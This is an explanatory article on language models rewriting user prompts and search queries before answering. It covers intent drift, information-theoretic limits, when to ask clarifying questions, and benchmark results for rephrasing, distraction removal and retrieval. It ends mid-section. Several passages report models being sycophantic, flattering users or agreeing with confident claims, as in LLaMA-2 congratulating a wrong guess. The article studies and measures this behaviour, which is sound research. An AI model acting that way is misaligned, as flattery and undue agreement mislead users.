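# Automated prompt rewriting by language models: when intermediate specification steps help and when they distort user intent

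## What prompt rewriting is and how it can help or mislead

In prompt rewriting, a language model, a program trained to read and produce text, turns a user's words into a new text that a later step works from. Chat assistants, search tools, image generators and coding agents all use it, often without showing the user the new text. People type short, vague requests, and designers add this step because they expect models to do better with longer, more exact ones.

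Suppose someone types the request "Plan a quiet weekend in Cambridge." In a single pass, one model reads this request and writes an itinerary. That model is the generator, the term for whatever produces the final answer, image, search result or program. The generator may reason at length first. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) describes a single call in which the model must identify ambiguities, propose interpretations and select one before it answers. This is still a single pass because the generator can read the original request throughout.

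A staged pipeline puts one or more rewriting steps before the generator. A rewriter, which may be a second model or a separate call to the same one, reads the user's six-word prompt and writes something like this: "Create a two-day itinerary for a couple visiting Cambridge, England. Include college gardens, a riverside walk and a good restaurant for each evening, and avoid crowded attractions." The generator then works from this rewrite. It is a better brief for a travel planner than the original, but it adds a couple, a country and two restaurant dinners that the user never mentioned.

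The intent is what the user wanted, and the request expresses only part of it. If this user lives in Boston, is traveling alone and meant Cambridge, Massachusetts, the rewrite has drifted. Drift is a difference in meaning between the intent and a rewrite that adds, drops, substitutes or narrows something. Drift was more likely here because the request was underspecified, meaning that it left open choices the user cares about. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example "book a flight to London", which omits the budget, the departure time and the user's tolerance for layovers. They argue that no model, however capable, can supply these details without outside input. A short request is not necessarily underspecified. If the user would be happy in either Cambridge, leaving out the country does no harm.

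The research feature in ChatGPT is a commercial example of such a pipeline. OpenAI's *deep research* guide for developers describes its three steps. An intermediate model asks the user about preferences, goals or constraints; an intermediate model then combines the original request and the replies into a more detailed prompt; and the research model works from that prompt. Developers who call the research model directly do not get the first two steps, and the model will not ask for missing information. OpenAI offers sample instructions for developers who want to build their own rewriter, and these seem meant to prevent drift from the user's intent. The rewriter must include every detail the user gave, must not invent details the user left out, and must mark an essential but missing choice as open-ended. Yet the same instructions also tell the rewriter to ask for tables where they would help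 and to prefer official websites over aggregators for travel and product research, which are preferences the user may share but did not express.

### What a rewriter does to a request

"Rewriting" covers several operations with different risks. The table applies five of them to the Cambridge request.

| Operation | Possible rewrite | What it can gain | How it can drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword | "Suggest an itinerary for a peaceful two-day stay in Cambridge" | Wording that suits the generator | "Two-day stay" loses Saturday and Sunday, and with them the opening hours |
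| Add detail | "…with gardens, a riverside walk and a mid-priced hotel" | More for the generator to work with | Invented preferences |
| Choose one reading | "…in Cambridge, England" | No ambiguity left in the text | The wrong city |
| Drop material | "Weekend itinerary, Cambridge" | A shorter text with fewer distractions | "Quiet" is gone |
| Restate from history | "…in Cambridge, Massachusetts," because the user earlier mentioned living in Boston | Facts that the request lacks | An old fact that no longer applies |

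Real rewriters usually do several of these at once, and the literature on search classifies the methods differently. *A Survey of Query Optimization in Large Language Models* (2024) separates expansion (adding related terms), decomposition (splitting one question into several), disambiguation (adding constraints that narrow the possible meanings) and abstraction (moving to a more general question first). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds a more unusual method, in which a model guesses an answer and the system searches with the guess. According to that paper, expansion helps a search find more relevant material but can also introduce noise.

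Rewrites that drop material deserve particular suspicion because the result can look tidy. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, distinguish a condensing instruction from a preserving one in pipelines that solve mathematics problems. The condensing instruction tells a stage to pass on the numerical quantities and exactly what the problem asks, and the preserving instruction adds "every relationship stated between them." A list such as "12 apples, 5 pears, find the total cost" may have every number right but omit the sentence needed to solve the problem.

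Two further design choices affect how much damage a bad rewrite can do. The first is whether the user sees the rewrite. If the system shows it before generating, the user in Boston can delete "England", at least if the text is short enough that people read it. If the system hides it, as some image generators have, the user has to infer from the result what the rewrite changed. The second is whether the generator receives the original request. In a replacement design, it receives only the rewrite. Other designs pass the original along too, which Bu and colleagues call re-grounding. They place the original problem above a stage's input and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. The choices are independent, so a system can show the user its rewrite and still withhold the original request from the generator.

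### What a rewrite cannot add

Information theory sets a limit on what rewriting can achieve. Let I be the intent, X the request and Z the rewrite. The mutual information between two quantities, written I(A;B), measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. (The notation is unlucky here: I before a bracket is mutual information, and I inside it is the intent.) If the rewriter sees only the request, then

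I(I;Z) ≤ I(I;X).

This is the data processing inequality. The rewrite cannot carry more information about the intent than the request did.

The proof takes two lines, and *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, builds it from the same ingredients. One can count the information that X and Z together hold about I in either order:

I(I;X) + I(I;Z|X) = I(I;Z) + I(I;X|Z).

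The bar means "given." The rewriter worked only from X, so once X is known, Z adds nothing about the intent, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. That term is the exact size of the loss, measured as what the request still adds about the intent after one has read the rewrite. It is zero when the rewrite keeps all the information the request gave about the intent.

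Suppose that seven in ten people who type the Cambridge request mean England and three in ten mean Massachusetts. The uncertainty about the city is then about 0.88 bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. The rewriter writes "England" because England is more common. Anyone who knows how the rewriter works is as uncertain as before, but the text now reads as if the matter were settled. If the rewrite replaces the original, the generator gets no indication that there was a second reading. Passing the original along with the rewrite removes this loss, since the two together contain as much information about the intent as the original alone, though a generator may still follow the confident rewrite over the vague original.

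The inequality holds whenever the rewrite depends on the intent only through the request, even if the rewriter is random and knows a great deal about the world. Knowing that most people mean England helps the rewriter interpret the request, but that knowledge is the same for every user, so it provides no further information about what this user meant.

The stronger claim that the single pass will also *perform* at least as well needs further support. Tran and Kiela prove a version of it for messages between language-model steps, with the correct answer in place of intent. A model with the full context could produce the same message for itself and then apply any rule for answering from it, so its lowest achievable error cannot be higher than that of a model that sees only the message. The same argument applies to a generator that sees the request and could do the rewriter's work on the way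 to its answer. But the argument concerns the best possible reader. Tran and Kiela assume that the single model uses its context perfectly, and *PACE* (2026) lists two conditions for the bound to hold in practice: an equal total budget of reasoning tokens (the word fragments a model writes while thinking), and no decline in the single model's reasoning as its context grows. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, point to a related theorem by Ao and colleagues, which says that a network of delegated steps cannot beat one central decision maker with the same information unless new signals arrive from outside.

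### Why the output can still improve

Each of those conditions fails somewhere, which leaves room for a rewriter to be useful.

The generator may fail to infer what the request implies. A person reads "quiet" and thinks of crowds, late bars and perhaps the week of a graduation ceremony; a weak generator may simply put the word "quiet" in the title. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this a formal treatment. They fix a family V of predictors that a limited reader can use and define H_V(Y|X) as the lowest average surprise, in negative log-probability, that any predictor in V achieves on Y after seeing X. The usable information in X about Y is then

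I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X),

the drop in surprise compared with seeing nothing. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds. If V is limited, processing can increase it. Their example is an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, the ciphertext holds as much as the plain text, but for an ordinary reader decryption turns something useless into something useful. A rewriter that spells out what "quiet" implies does a modest version of the same job. Tran and Kiela make a similar allowance for long or noisy contexts: their inequality compares the message with the full context, and it gives no guarantee about the degraded part of that context that a real model manages to use.

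The rewrite may also suit the generator's input format better. A search index matches words, so a user's question can miss a document that answers it in different words. OpenAI's research model expects fully formed prompts. In such cases the rewriter can help by producing the kind of text the generator handles well, even if it interprets the user's intent no better than the generator does.

A rewriter can also draw on sources other than the prompt. If it sees a conversation history H as well as the prompt X, the information its rewrite Z carries about the user's intent I is bounded by I(I;Z) ≤ I(I;X,H), and this limit can be much higher than I(I;X), the limit for the prompt alone. For example, if a prompt uses a name shared by two cities, a remark about living in Boston, a document collection that covers only one of the cities, or the user's reply to a question can indicate which one the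 user means. A fair comparison has to give the same source to the single pass that answers without rewriting, because if only the rewriter sees the history, any gain is partly due to the history.

### Committing, covering both or asking

When the system has no further source to consult, it must decide how to handle its uncertainty about which Cambridge the user means. If the odds are still 0.7 for England and 0.3 for Massachusetts, and a plan for the right city scores 1 and a plan for the wrong city scores 0, committing to England scores 0.7 on average. An answer with a shorter plan for each city scores 0.8 whichever city the user meant. Asking a clarifying question first ("Which Cambridge?") scores highest, at 0.9, because the system can then write the right plan for a score of 1 and loses only 0.1 for the interruption.

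Now suppose the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, perhaps because the user writes from London. Committing scores 0.95, while covering both readings still scores 0.8 and asking still scores 0.9, so committing is now better than asking. If p is the probability of the more likely reading and c is the amount that asking takes off the score, committing scores p and asking scores 1 − c. The two scores are equal when p = 1 − c, which is 0.9 here. If asking is impossible, committing is better than covering both when p is above 0.8.

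Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* sets out this reasoning for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and decided whether to open the calendar. Plotted against the probability that the user has a given goal, each option's expected value is a straight line, and the highest line at any probability marks the best option. The points where the best option changes give LookOut two thresholds, between doing nothing and asking, and between asking and acting. Dong and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. They define the value of a question as the expected score after the answer minus the score of the best action available now, and their system asks only when this value exceeds the penalty for asking. At a probability of 0.7, the best action now is to cover both possibilities, which scores 0.8, so the question is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, twice the penalty. At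 0.95 it is worth 0.05, half the penalty.

The break-even point between guessing and asking depends on the stakes. An earlier edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. If a wrong guess scores −1 instead of 0, because the system has already paid for a hotel in the wrong country, the expected score for committing with a 0.95 chance of being right falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the same as asking. Easy corrections make guessing more attractive. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) models users who can correct the assistant after it acts. If correcting a wrong plan lowers the score by 0.2, committing with a 0.7 chance of being right scores 1 − 0.3 × 0.2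 = 0.94, which beats asking. This only works if the user notices the mistake, and a user who would spot a plan full of English colleges may miss a hidden assumption about the budget.

A rewriter that always produces one confident brief commits to a single reading, however uncertain that reading is. It could instead write "give a short plan for each Cambridge," or ask which one the user means. Selective rewriting, a more cautious policy, decides for each request whether to use the rewrite or the original. All of these approaches depend on the probabilities being roughly right. If a rewriter assigns a probability of 0.95 to a reading whose true probability is 0.7, it will commit to that reading and score 0.7, when asking would have scored 0.9.

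### Why a better rating does not settle the matter

Output ratings combine quality with fit to what the user wanted, and a rewriter can raise the first while lowering the second. A judge shown the six-word request and two itineraries, one vague and one with gardens, a river and restaurant names, will probably prefer the detailed one, but the judge does not know that the user lives in Boston. The average score can rise even when rewriting makes some results much worse. If rewriting raises the scores for 90 requests out of 100 by 0.1 each and lowers the other 10 by 0.5 each, the mean still rises by 0.04.

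Ratings from the actual users are better evidence, but they can also measure something other than fidelity, since a user may be delighted by a plan that has little to do with the original idea. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that when the reward can take any value along a scale, maximizing it is not equivalent to discovering the intent. The answer that covers both cities scores 0.8 even though the city the user meant was never identified. A poor rating doesn't prove drift either, because a generator can produce a bad result from a faithful rewrite. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates these two failures, information that a message lost and information that the receiving model had but did not use.

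*It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of linguistic bias, checks rewrites more directly. Researchers rewrote real chat prompts in different styles and had annotators judge whether each rewrite preserved the original task, separately from any rating of the answers. This catches a rewrite that drops "quiet" but cannot catch one that picks the wrong Cambridge, because the annotators have only the original request to compare with. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) gets closer to the user's intent by hiding omitted information from the assistant and using it in the evaluation. Such a test can penalize a fluent answer to the wrong question, but only for details that someone recorded beforehand.

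## Rephrasing a question before answering it

Factual questions are a good first test of rewriters because researchers know the right answers in advance and can count how often a model gives them. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Rephrase and Respond* that a model should restate a question in its own words, with more detail, before answering it. Their motivating example is "Was Mother Teresa born on an even month?" She was born in August, the eighth month, so the answer is yes, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, sometimes replied that August is an odd month.

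The researchers who devised the question had blamed weak reasoning, because GPT-4 could recall the date but had to be led through the steps. Deng and colleagues looked at the model's explanations and found that in some of them GPT-4 had treated an even month as a month with an even number of days. August has 31 days, so "no" is correct under that reading, but it isn't the intended one. Most people would never notice this second reading, so the user has no reason to rule it out.

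The method has two forms. In the one-prompt form, the user adds an instruction such as "Reword and elaborate on the inquiry, then provide an answer," and the model writes its rephrasing and its answer in a single pass. The two-step form is a staged pipeline in which a rewriter first receives the question and an instruction to rephrase and expand it while keeping all the information. The generator, which can be a different model, then receives both versions, with an instruction to answer the original question using its answer to the rephrased one. Because the generator can compare the two versions, it may catch a rewrite that has changed the question's meaning, which a search engine working only from the rewrite cannot do.

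Deng and colleagues ran GPT-4 on ten tasks in October 2023. The table compares its accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy under the one-prompt form.

| Task | Questions | Original (%) | Rephrased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born on an even day? | 105 | 54.29 | 93.33 |
| Born in an even month? | 105 | 58.10 | 83.96 |
| Born in an even year? | 105 | 57.14 | 89.52 |
| Which of two people is older? | 104 | 98.44 | 100 |
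| CSQA (commonsense, multiple choice) | 220 | 84.09 | 85.45 |
| Working out a date | 369 | 69.92 | 75.88 |
| Sports (is this sentence plausible?) | 220 | 79.55 | 84.54 |
| Join the last letters of two words | 220 | 52.05 | 99.09 |
| Join the last letters of four words | 220 | 21.36 | 86.82 |
| Is the coin still heads up? | 220 | 74.55 | 99.09 |
| Average of the ten tasks | | 64.95 | 89.77 |

These scores come from a model that is now three years old, but their pattern is still informative. The average gain is almost 25 points, but gains vary widely between tasks. The even-or-odd questions have only two possible answers, so GPT-4 started barely above chance. On CSQA, the gain was three questions out of 220, and one of the four alternative instructions that Deng and colleagues tried left GPT-4 at 83.33%, slightly below its original score. Over all ten tasks, the alternatives averaged between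 87% and 89%, so the overall effect does not depend on one particular wording.

Weaker models gained less. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, did slightly worse on Sports after rephrasing the questions themselves. Deng and colleagues then gave Vicuna GPT-4's rephrasings in place of its own, and its accuracy rose by 3.6 to 5 points on five tasks. On the even-month questions, it rose from 56.19% to 60.95%, or five more right answers out of 105.

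### Clearer meaning, more working or a second look

Deng and colleagues attribute the gains to resolved ambiguity, and they take a large gain as a sign of a badly designed question. That explanation fits the even-month question well, but not the task with the largest gain, which asks for the last letters of "Mia Mariana Marcos Xavier" joined together. Accuracy on that task rose from 21.36% to 86.82%, though it is hard to think of a second reading of the question. Vicuna's results also count against ambiguity as the whole explanation. Even with GPT-4's wording, Vicuna scored only 10.45% on the two-word version of the letters task, where GPT-4 scored 99.09%, so unclear phrasing cannot have been Vicuna's main problem.

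A model that rephrases a question writes more text before answering, and some of that text may already be working out the answer. For example, "Find the last letter of each word, then join the letters in order" restates the letters task but also gives a procedure for solving it. Models usually do better on such problems when they reason in writing first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. So an instruction to "elaborate" could raise a score simply by letting the model start reasoning before it answers.

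In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) show that rewording a prompt can unintentionally change a model's accuracy by changing how often it writes out its working. They asked 29 models for only the final answer, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 43% of replies ran past 16 tokens. In a second condition, they wrote the opening of the answer for the model and cut it off after 16 more tokens, which left no room for working. They then reworded the sentence requesting the final answer and left the mathematics problem unchanged. In every model whose share of long answers shifted appreciably, accuracy rose with that share, while accuracy in the second condition hardly moved.

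Ariel and colleagues did not test rephrasing, but their forced condition would be a good way to do so. One could show a model the original question and a finished rephrasing, force an immediate answer, and measure how much of the gain from rephrasing remains. If most of it disappeared, writing the rephrasing had helped mainly by giving the model room to think before answering.

A 2023 result suggests that rephrasing a question does more than get the model to write out more steps. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-4 four worked examples of a task that asks for the last letter of each word, but deliberately wrote the steps to pick out the first letter. GPT-4 tended to copy the flawed steps and got 52.27% of the four-word problems right. When the researchers added an instruction to rephrase the question, it got 95.45%. GPT-4 wrote out steps in both cases, so doing so doesn't explain the difference.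 Restating the question seems to have helped the model follow the question instead of the flawed examples.

Rephrasing may help simply because the model processes the question a second time. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this by pasting the whole prompt in twice. These models process text from left to right, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If a list of answer options comes before the question, the model processes the options without any information from the question. When the prompt is repeated, every token in the second copy can draw on the complete first copy.

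The experiments covered seven models on ten benchmark set-ups, with the models told not to reason. Repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of the 70 comparisons and significantly worsened them in none, at the 10% level. The replies did not get longer, so extra working cannot explain the gains. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help, so input length cannot explain them either. The benefit was larger when the options came before the question, as the left-to-right account predicts. On a task built to exploit the effect, which asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%.

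Both forms of Rephrase and Respond place a second version of the question after the first, so repetition may account for some of their gain, though probably not all of it. An exact second copy of "even month" leaves the strange reading as available as before, whereas "a month whose number is even" rules it out. Comparing a rephrased copy with an exact one, on the same questions and with the same limit on answer length, would settle how much of the gain comes from repetition.

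Another approach replaces the original question with a reworded one. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, suspected that models fail some mathematics problems because the sentences have an unfamiliar structure. For each problem a model had got wrong, they found one with similar grammar that it had got right, and had a language model rewrite the failed problem to match. They then gave the rewritten problems to the five models they were testing, all with seven or eight billion parameters. LLaMA-3 correctly answered 103 of the GSM8K problems it had previously failed, which raised its accuracy from 75.44% to 83.25%.

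That gain is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers reworded only the failed problems, so the score could not fall. LLaMA-3 had answered about 995 problems correctly at the first attempt. If rewording would have made it fail roughly one in ten of those, the net gain would be zero. The researchers also did not test an arbitrary paraphrase, which might have corrected some wrong answers too. Williamson and colleagues find that, for all five models, the failed GSM8K problems score higher on their measure of grammatical complexity. But that measure includes a count of nouns, names, numbers and verbs, so a high score may partly mean that the problem is long and has more quantities to keep track of. They checked by hand that the rewording preserved the meaning, but only for ten pairs, all of which the models had answered correctly after the rewording.

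### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models reason at length before they answer, without being told to. Ariel and colleagues note that users can no longer switch this off in the flagship models of three leading developers. There seems to be no published test of Rephrase and Respond on such models, but most of the indirect evidence suggests that the instruction to rephrase would add little.

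The closest thing to a retest is *ORPP* (Duan, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which tested newer models without built-in reasoning and included rephrasing as a baseline for another prompting method. The rephrasing prompt asked the model to restate the question in an easier, less ambiguous form and then solve it step by step. Across six benchmarks and two sizes of the model Qwen2.5, the effect ranged from a loss of 3.03 points to a gain of 4.54. Both extremes came from GPQA, a set of 198 very difficult science questions, on which the smaller model lost and the larger one gained. Both models got worse on MATH, a set of competition problems. Averaged over the twelve comparisons, rephrasing and then solving step by step added about half a point, while asking only for step-by-step thinking added 1.7. The average gain from rephrasing was far below the 25 points reported in 2023, although these benchmarks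 are harder and contain fewer questions that are easy to misread.

Repeating a prompt word for word also helps much less when a model reasons before answering. When Leviathan and colleagues asked their models to think step by step, repetition gave 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. They expected this, because models often begin their written reasoning by repeating the question.

In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that three open reasoning models began 71% to 86% of their reasoning on GSM8K by restating the question. One of the models answered 63.8% of problems correctly when it restated the question and 57.2% when it didn't, but the problems may also have differed in difficulty. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which they took reasoning that had led to a wrong answer, cut it off halfway and let the model continue, either with no addition or after inserting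 "now I need to look back at the question again:". The insertion raised accuracy from 15.85% to 26.22% in one reasoning model and from 21.34% to 29.27% in another. A model without reasoning training stayed at 10.56%.

This makes it likely that returning to the question helps within a long chain of reasoning. But the experiment lacks a third condition that replaces the look back with a neutral interruption such as "let me check this", so part of the gain could come from any nudge to reconsider. Restating can also entrench a mistake. Hao and colleagues found that a model assigns higher probability to its subsequent reasoning after a restatement, and that the increase is slightly larger when the final answer is wrong, which they compare to confirmation bias. For example, a model that starts by restating "even month" as "month with an even number of days" becomes more likely to reason toward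 the wrong answer.

More restating isn't always better, either. In *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026), a study of mathematics problems embedded in very long prompts, DeepSeek-V3.2 copied far more of the prompt into its reasoning when it failed than when it succeeded. The pattern holds among problems that need the same number of steps. This is still a correlation, and the model may copy more because it is already struggling with the problem. But copying from such long prompts uses many tokens, and most of the copied text is irrelevant to the answer.

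Wording still matters. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often a model gives the same answer when a prompt is repeated exactly and when it is replaced with an equivalent version. In one task, GPT-5 gave the same answer 93.7% of the time when the prompt was identical and 85.7% when it was equivalent. A rewriter placed in front of a reasoning model can therefore change the answer even when it keeps the meaning. The gap measures agreement rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show which version works better.

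### Deleting text instead of adding it

Unlike Rephrase and Respond, which requires the rewriter to keep everything in the question, Weston and Sukhbaatar's (2023) *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* removes parts of the prompt. A first call to the model rewrites the prompt without its irrelevant or opinionated parts, and a second call answers from the rewrite alone, which makes this a replacement design. "System 2" is a psychological term for slow, deliberate thinking, as opposed to the quick associations that can mislead a model.

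In one question from their trivia test, the user asked which American actor also performs with the band Dogstar and tentatively guessed Johnny Depp. LLaMA-2-70B-chat wrongly congratulated the user on being right, but it named Keanu Reeves once the rewriter had removed the guess. Across 200 prompts with such remarks, rewriting raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% the model reached when the prompts contained no opinion. On school mathematics problems with one irrelevant sentence on the same topic, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 61.3%.

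Weston and Sukhbaatar also tried giving LLaMA-2 the original prompt along with the rewrite. This restores whatever the rewriter removed, but accuracy fell from 80.3% to 74.5% because the input again included the user's guess, which still biased the model's answers. The rewrite's benefit here depended on withholding the original. Telling the model to answer without bias, with no rewriting, reached only 71.7%.

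The same design is dangerous when the deleted text matters. Weston and Sukhbaatar acknowledge that information is lost if the rewriter wrongly judges something irrelevant, and their results include a mild case. The ordinary model did better with a user's correct guess than without it, but System 2 Attention lost that advantage, which is a real disadvantage for users who are usually right.

Weston and Sukhbaatar also tested longer answers. In this test, the user quotes an argument, asks for comments and adds a remark such as "I like this argument." GPT-4 then scored the comments for objectivity, with top marks for a neutral tone. System 2 Attention scored 3.82 out of 5, against 2.23 for the ordinary prompt. This was also higher than the 3.0 the model scored when the prompt had no added remark, and they suggest that the rewriter may have been removing slanted text from the argument itself.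 If so, the model was commenting on a toned-down version instead of the argument the user asked about, and this departure from the request raised its score.

The rewriter is told to produce a version of the question that "does not include user bias/preference." This is harmless for a trivia question, but applied literally to "Plan a quiet weekend in Cambridge," it would delete "quiet," a preference that is most of what the user said about the weekend.

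Nearly all the tests so far use questions with one fixed answer. Keanu Reeves plays in Dogstar whatever the user believes, so a rewriter can discard the belief with little harm. Success on such questions is weak evidence about requests where the right response depends on who is asking. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) came closer to those requests and tested more recent models. It and its matching prompts covered 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, each reworded as statements, beliefs and convictions, so that "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" also appeared as a claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to every version, and two language models graded the replies for sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement. Replies to the questions showed almost no sycophancy, but replies to the claims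 showed much more, and the models agreed more when the user sounded more certain.

The researchers then had a model turn each claim back into a question before it was answered. In the one-step version, a single model wrote and answered the question with the original claim still in view. In the two-step version, one model wrote the question and a second model answered it without seeing the claim. On the study's statistical scale, where lower numbers mean less sycophancy, leaving the claim unchanged scored 1.13, telling the model not to be sycophantic scored 0.51, the one-step version scored 0.16 and the two-step version scored −0.55. As with System 2 Attention, the version that hid the original wording reduced sycophancy the most.

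The result is useful, particularly because it holds for models much newer than LLaMA-2. But the graders checked for five kinds of sycophancy, such as excessive agreement and flattery, not whether the reply suited the person. Someone who writes "I'm convinced I should leave my job" may want an assistant to challenge the idea, and a neutral question helps with that. Or they may have already decided and want help carrying out the decision. The rewritten question, "Should a person leave their job?", doesn't show the second model which kind of help they want.

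## Rewriting search queries

In search, a program called a retriever ranks documents against the user's query, usually with no way of working out what the user meant. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model then writes an answer from the highest-ranked documents. Many such systems rewrite the query first and search with the rewrite alone, which makes them replacement designs. If the rewrite leads to the wrong documents, the language model never receives the right ones.

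The effect of rewording a query depends on the retriever. BM25, the standard keyword method, scores documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to convert the query and every document into vectors (long lists of numbers), then ranks documents by how well their vectors match the query's. "Car" can match "automobile" because the network has learned to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Learned sparse retrievers such as SPLADE match weighted words, as BM25 does, but they also use a neural network to add related words that the text doesn't contain.

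Most of the scores below are nDCG@10, which measures the quality of the first ten results. A relevant document gets full credit in first place, 0.63 of that in second, 0.29 in tenth and none below that. Dividing the total by the best possible total gives a score between 0 and 1.

### Query drift and imaginary documents

Search engines were adding words to queries long before language models existed. In pseudo relevance feedback, the engine runs the query once, treats the top results as relevant, adds words from them and searches again. According to the textbook entry *Pseudo relevance feedback* (2008), this mostly works, but if the query is about copper mines and the top few documents all concern mines in Chile, the second search may move toward documents about Chile, a problem called query drift. *Query-drift prevention for robust query expansion* proposes searching with both the original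 and the expanded query and merging the results, a remedy that has lasted.

Language models can expand a query from what they learned in training, without searching first. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, proposed HyDE, in which a model writes an imaginary document that answers the query and the retriever looks for real documents with similar vectors. On a set of web queries, this raised nDCG@10 from 0.445 to 0.613 for Contriever, a dense retriever trained without examples of relevant documents. The imaginary document may contain false details, but Gao and colleagues expect the vector to be too coarse to preserve them. HyDE averages the vectors of several imaginary documents, assuming that the query has only one meaning. If half of them described Cambridge, England, and half Cambridge, Massachusetts, the average might not represent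 either city well.

*Query2doc* (Wang, Yang and Wei, 2023) also had a model write a passage, but added it to the user's query instead of searching with it alone. For BM25, the query was repeated five times so that the longer passage would not outweigh it. On the same web queries, BM25 scored 0.512 with the query alone, 0.487 with the passage alone and 0.662 with both, so the passage improved the score only when added to the query.

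### One instruction, three collections

A simpler practice is to ask a model for one improved version of the query and search with that. Kotte (2026) tested this in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* with Ministral 8B, a small model. Kotte asked the model to rewrite each query to improve retrieval, "preserving the original intent while improving clarity and adding relevant context." Those aims can conflict because the model saw only the query and had to guess the context. By the data processing inequality, such a rewrite cannot add information about the user's intent, so any improvement in retrieval must come from a better match with the retriever and the documents.

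Kotte used three public collections: FiQA, with 648 questions about finance; SciFact, with 300 scientific claims; and TREC-COVID, with 50 queries about the pandemic. Kotte tested the two dense retrievers, MPNet and BGE, as released and again after extra training on finance questions. The table gives nDCG@10 before and after rewriting.

| Retriever | FiQA | SciFact | TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
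| MPNet | 0.500 → 0.448 | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.513 → 0.559 |
| BGE | 0.391 → 0.357 | 0.738 → 0.753 | 0.672 → 0.683 |
| MPNet with finance training | 0.507 → 0.452 | 0.658 → 0.659 | 0.509 → 0.563 |
| BGE with finance training | 0.408 → 0.383 | 0.742 → 0.734 | 0.722 → 0.717 |
| Mean relative change | −9.0% | +0.3% | +5.1% |

The loss on FiQA is the firmest result. It appears in all four rows, and the released MPNet's 95% confidence interval is −0.067 to −0.036. The gain on TREC-COVID is much less certain. With only 50 queries, MPNet's interval is +0.001 to +0.094, and its p-value of 0.024 is above the 0.017 threshold that Kotte set to allow for testing three collections. That test also covers only the released MPNet, which gained 8.9%. BGE hardly gained, and it lost a little after finance training.

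Rewriting helps many queries and hurts many others, which average scores don't show. On FiQA with the released MPNet, it worsened results for 225 queries, improved them for 122, and left them about the same for 301. Kotte read the 20 worst cases and found four patterns.

| Pattern | Query | Rewrite | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed terminology | "Is it possible to transfer stock into my Roth IRA?" | "How can I rollover stock into my Roth IRA?" | 1.0 → 0 |
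| Invented context | "How does 'taking over payments' work?" | "What is the process for 'taking over payments' in e-commerce platforms?" | 0.83 → 0 |
| Over-specification | "Tax: 1099 paper form" | "Form 1099-NEC tax filing instructions" | 0.63 → 0 |
| Over-formalization | "Does doing your 'research'/'homework' on stocks make any sense?" | "Is conducting independent research on stocks beneficial?" | 1.0 → 0 |

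The middle two clearly drift. The user had a question about personal finance, not online shops, and 1099-NEC is only one variant of the form. The Roth IRA rewrite drifts more subtly. It replaces "transfer," the only term the relevant document uses, and it changes the question from whether something is possible to how to do it, which assumes that it is possible.

Unlike the others, the last rewrite is one most people would accept as a fair paraphrase. It failed because the relevant document contains the phrase "doing your homework." Human annotators who checked only whether the rewrite kept the meaning would probably miss this problem.

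On TREC-COVID, the same kind of edit could greatly improve a search. One user asked which biomarkers predict a severe course of "2019-nCOV" infection, using an early name for the virus. The rewriter changed it to "COVID-19," the name most documents use, and the score rose from 0.32 to 0.87. Changing "rapid testing" to "rapid diagnostic tests" raised another query's score from 0.21 to 0.54.

### Whether the new words suit the documents

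On FiQA, about 95% to 96% of rewrites swapped some of the query's words, whether they hurt the search, helped it or made no difference. Kotte argues that the direction of the swap determines the outcome, and proposes two measures of that direction.

The first, the vocabulary overlap ratio, is

VOR = (distinct query words found in any relevant document) ÷ (distinct words in the query).

Replacing "transfer" with "rollover" lowers VOR. Computing VOR requires knowing the relevant documents, so it can explain a failure afterward but can't be used to predict one in a live system. On FiQA, rewriting lowered average VOR from 0.564 to 0.550, a statistically significant (p = 0.013) but small change. For a query of eleven words, about the average length on FiQA, this means losing one matching word in every six or seven queries. On TREC-COVID, VOR stayed at about 0.98. Some relevant document probably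 contains the old name for the virus, so VOR counts the old and new names equally.

Kotte therefore adds the corpus term frequency ratio,

CTF = (frequency of the new word in the collection) ÷ (frequency of the word it replaced),

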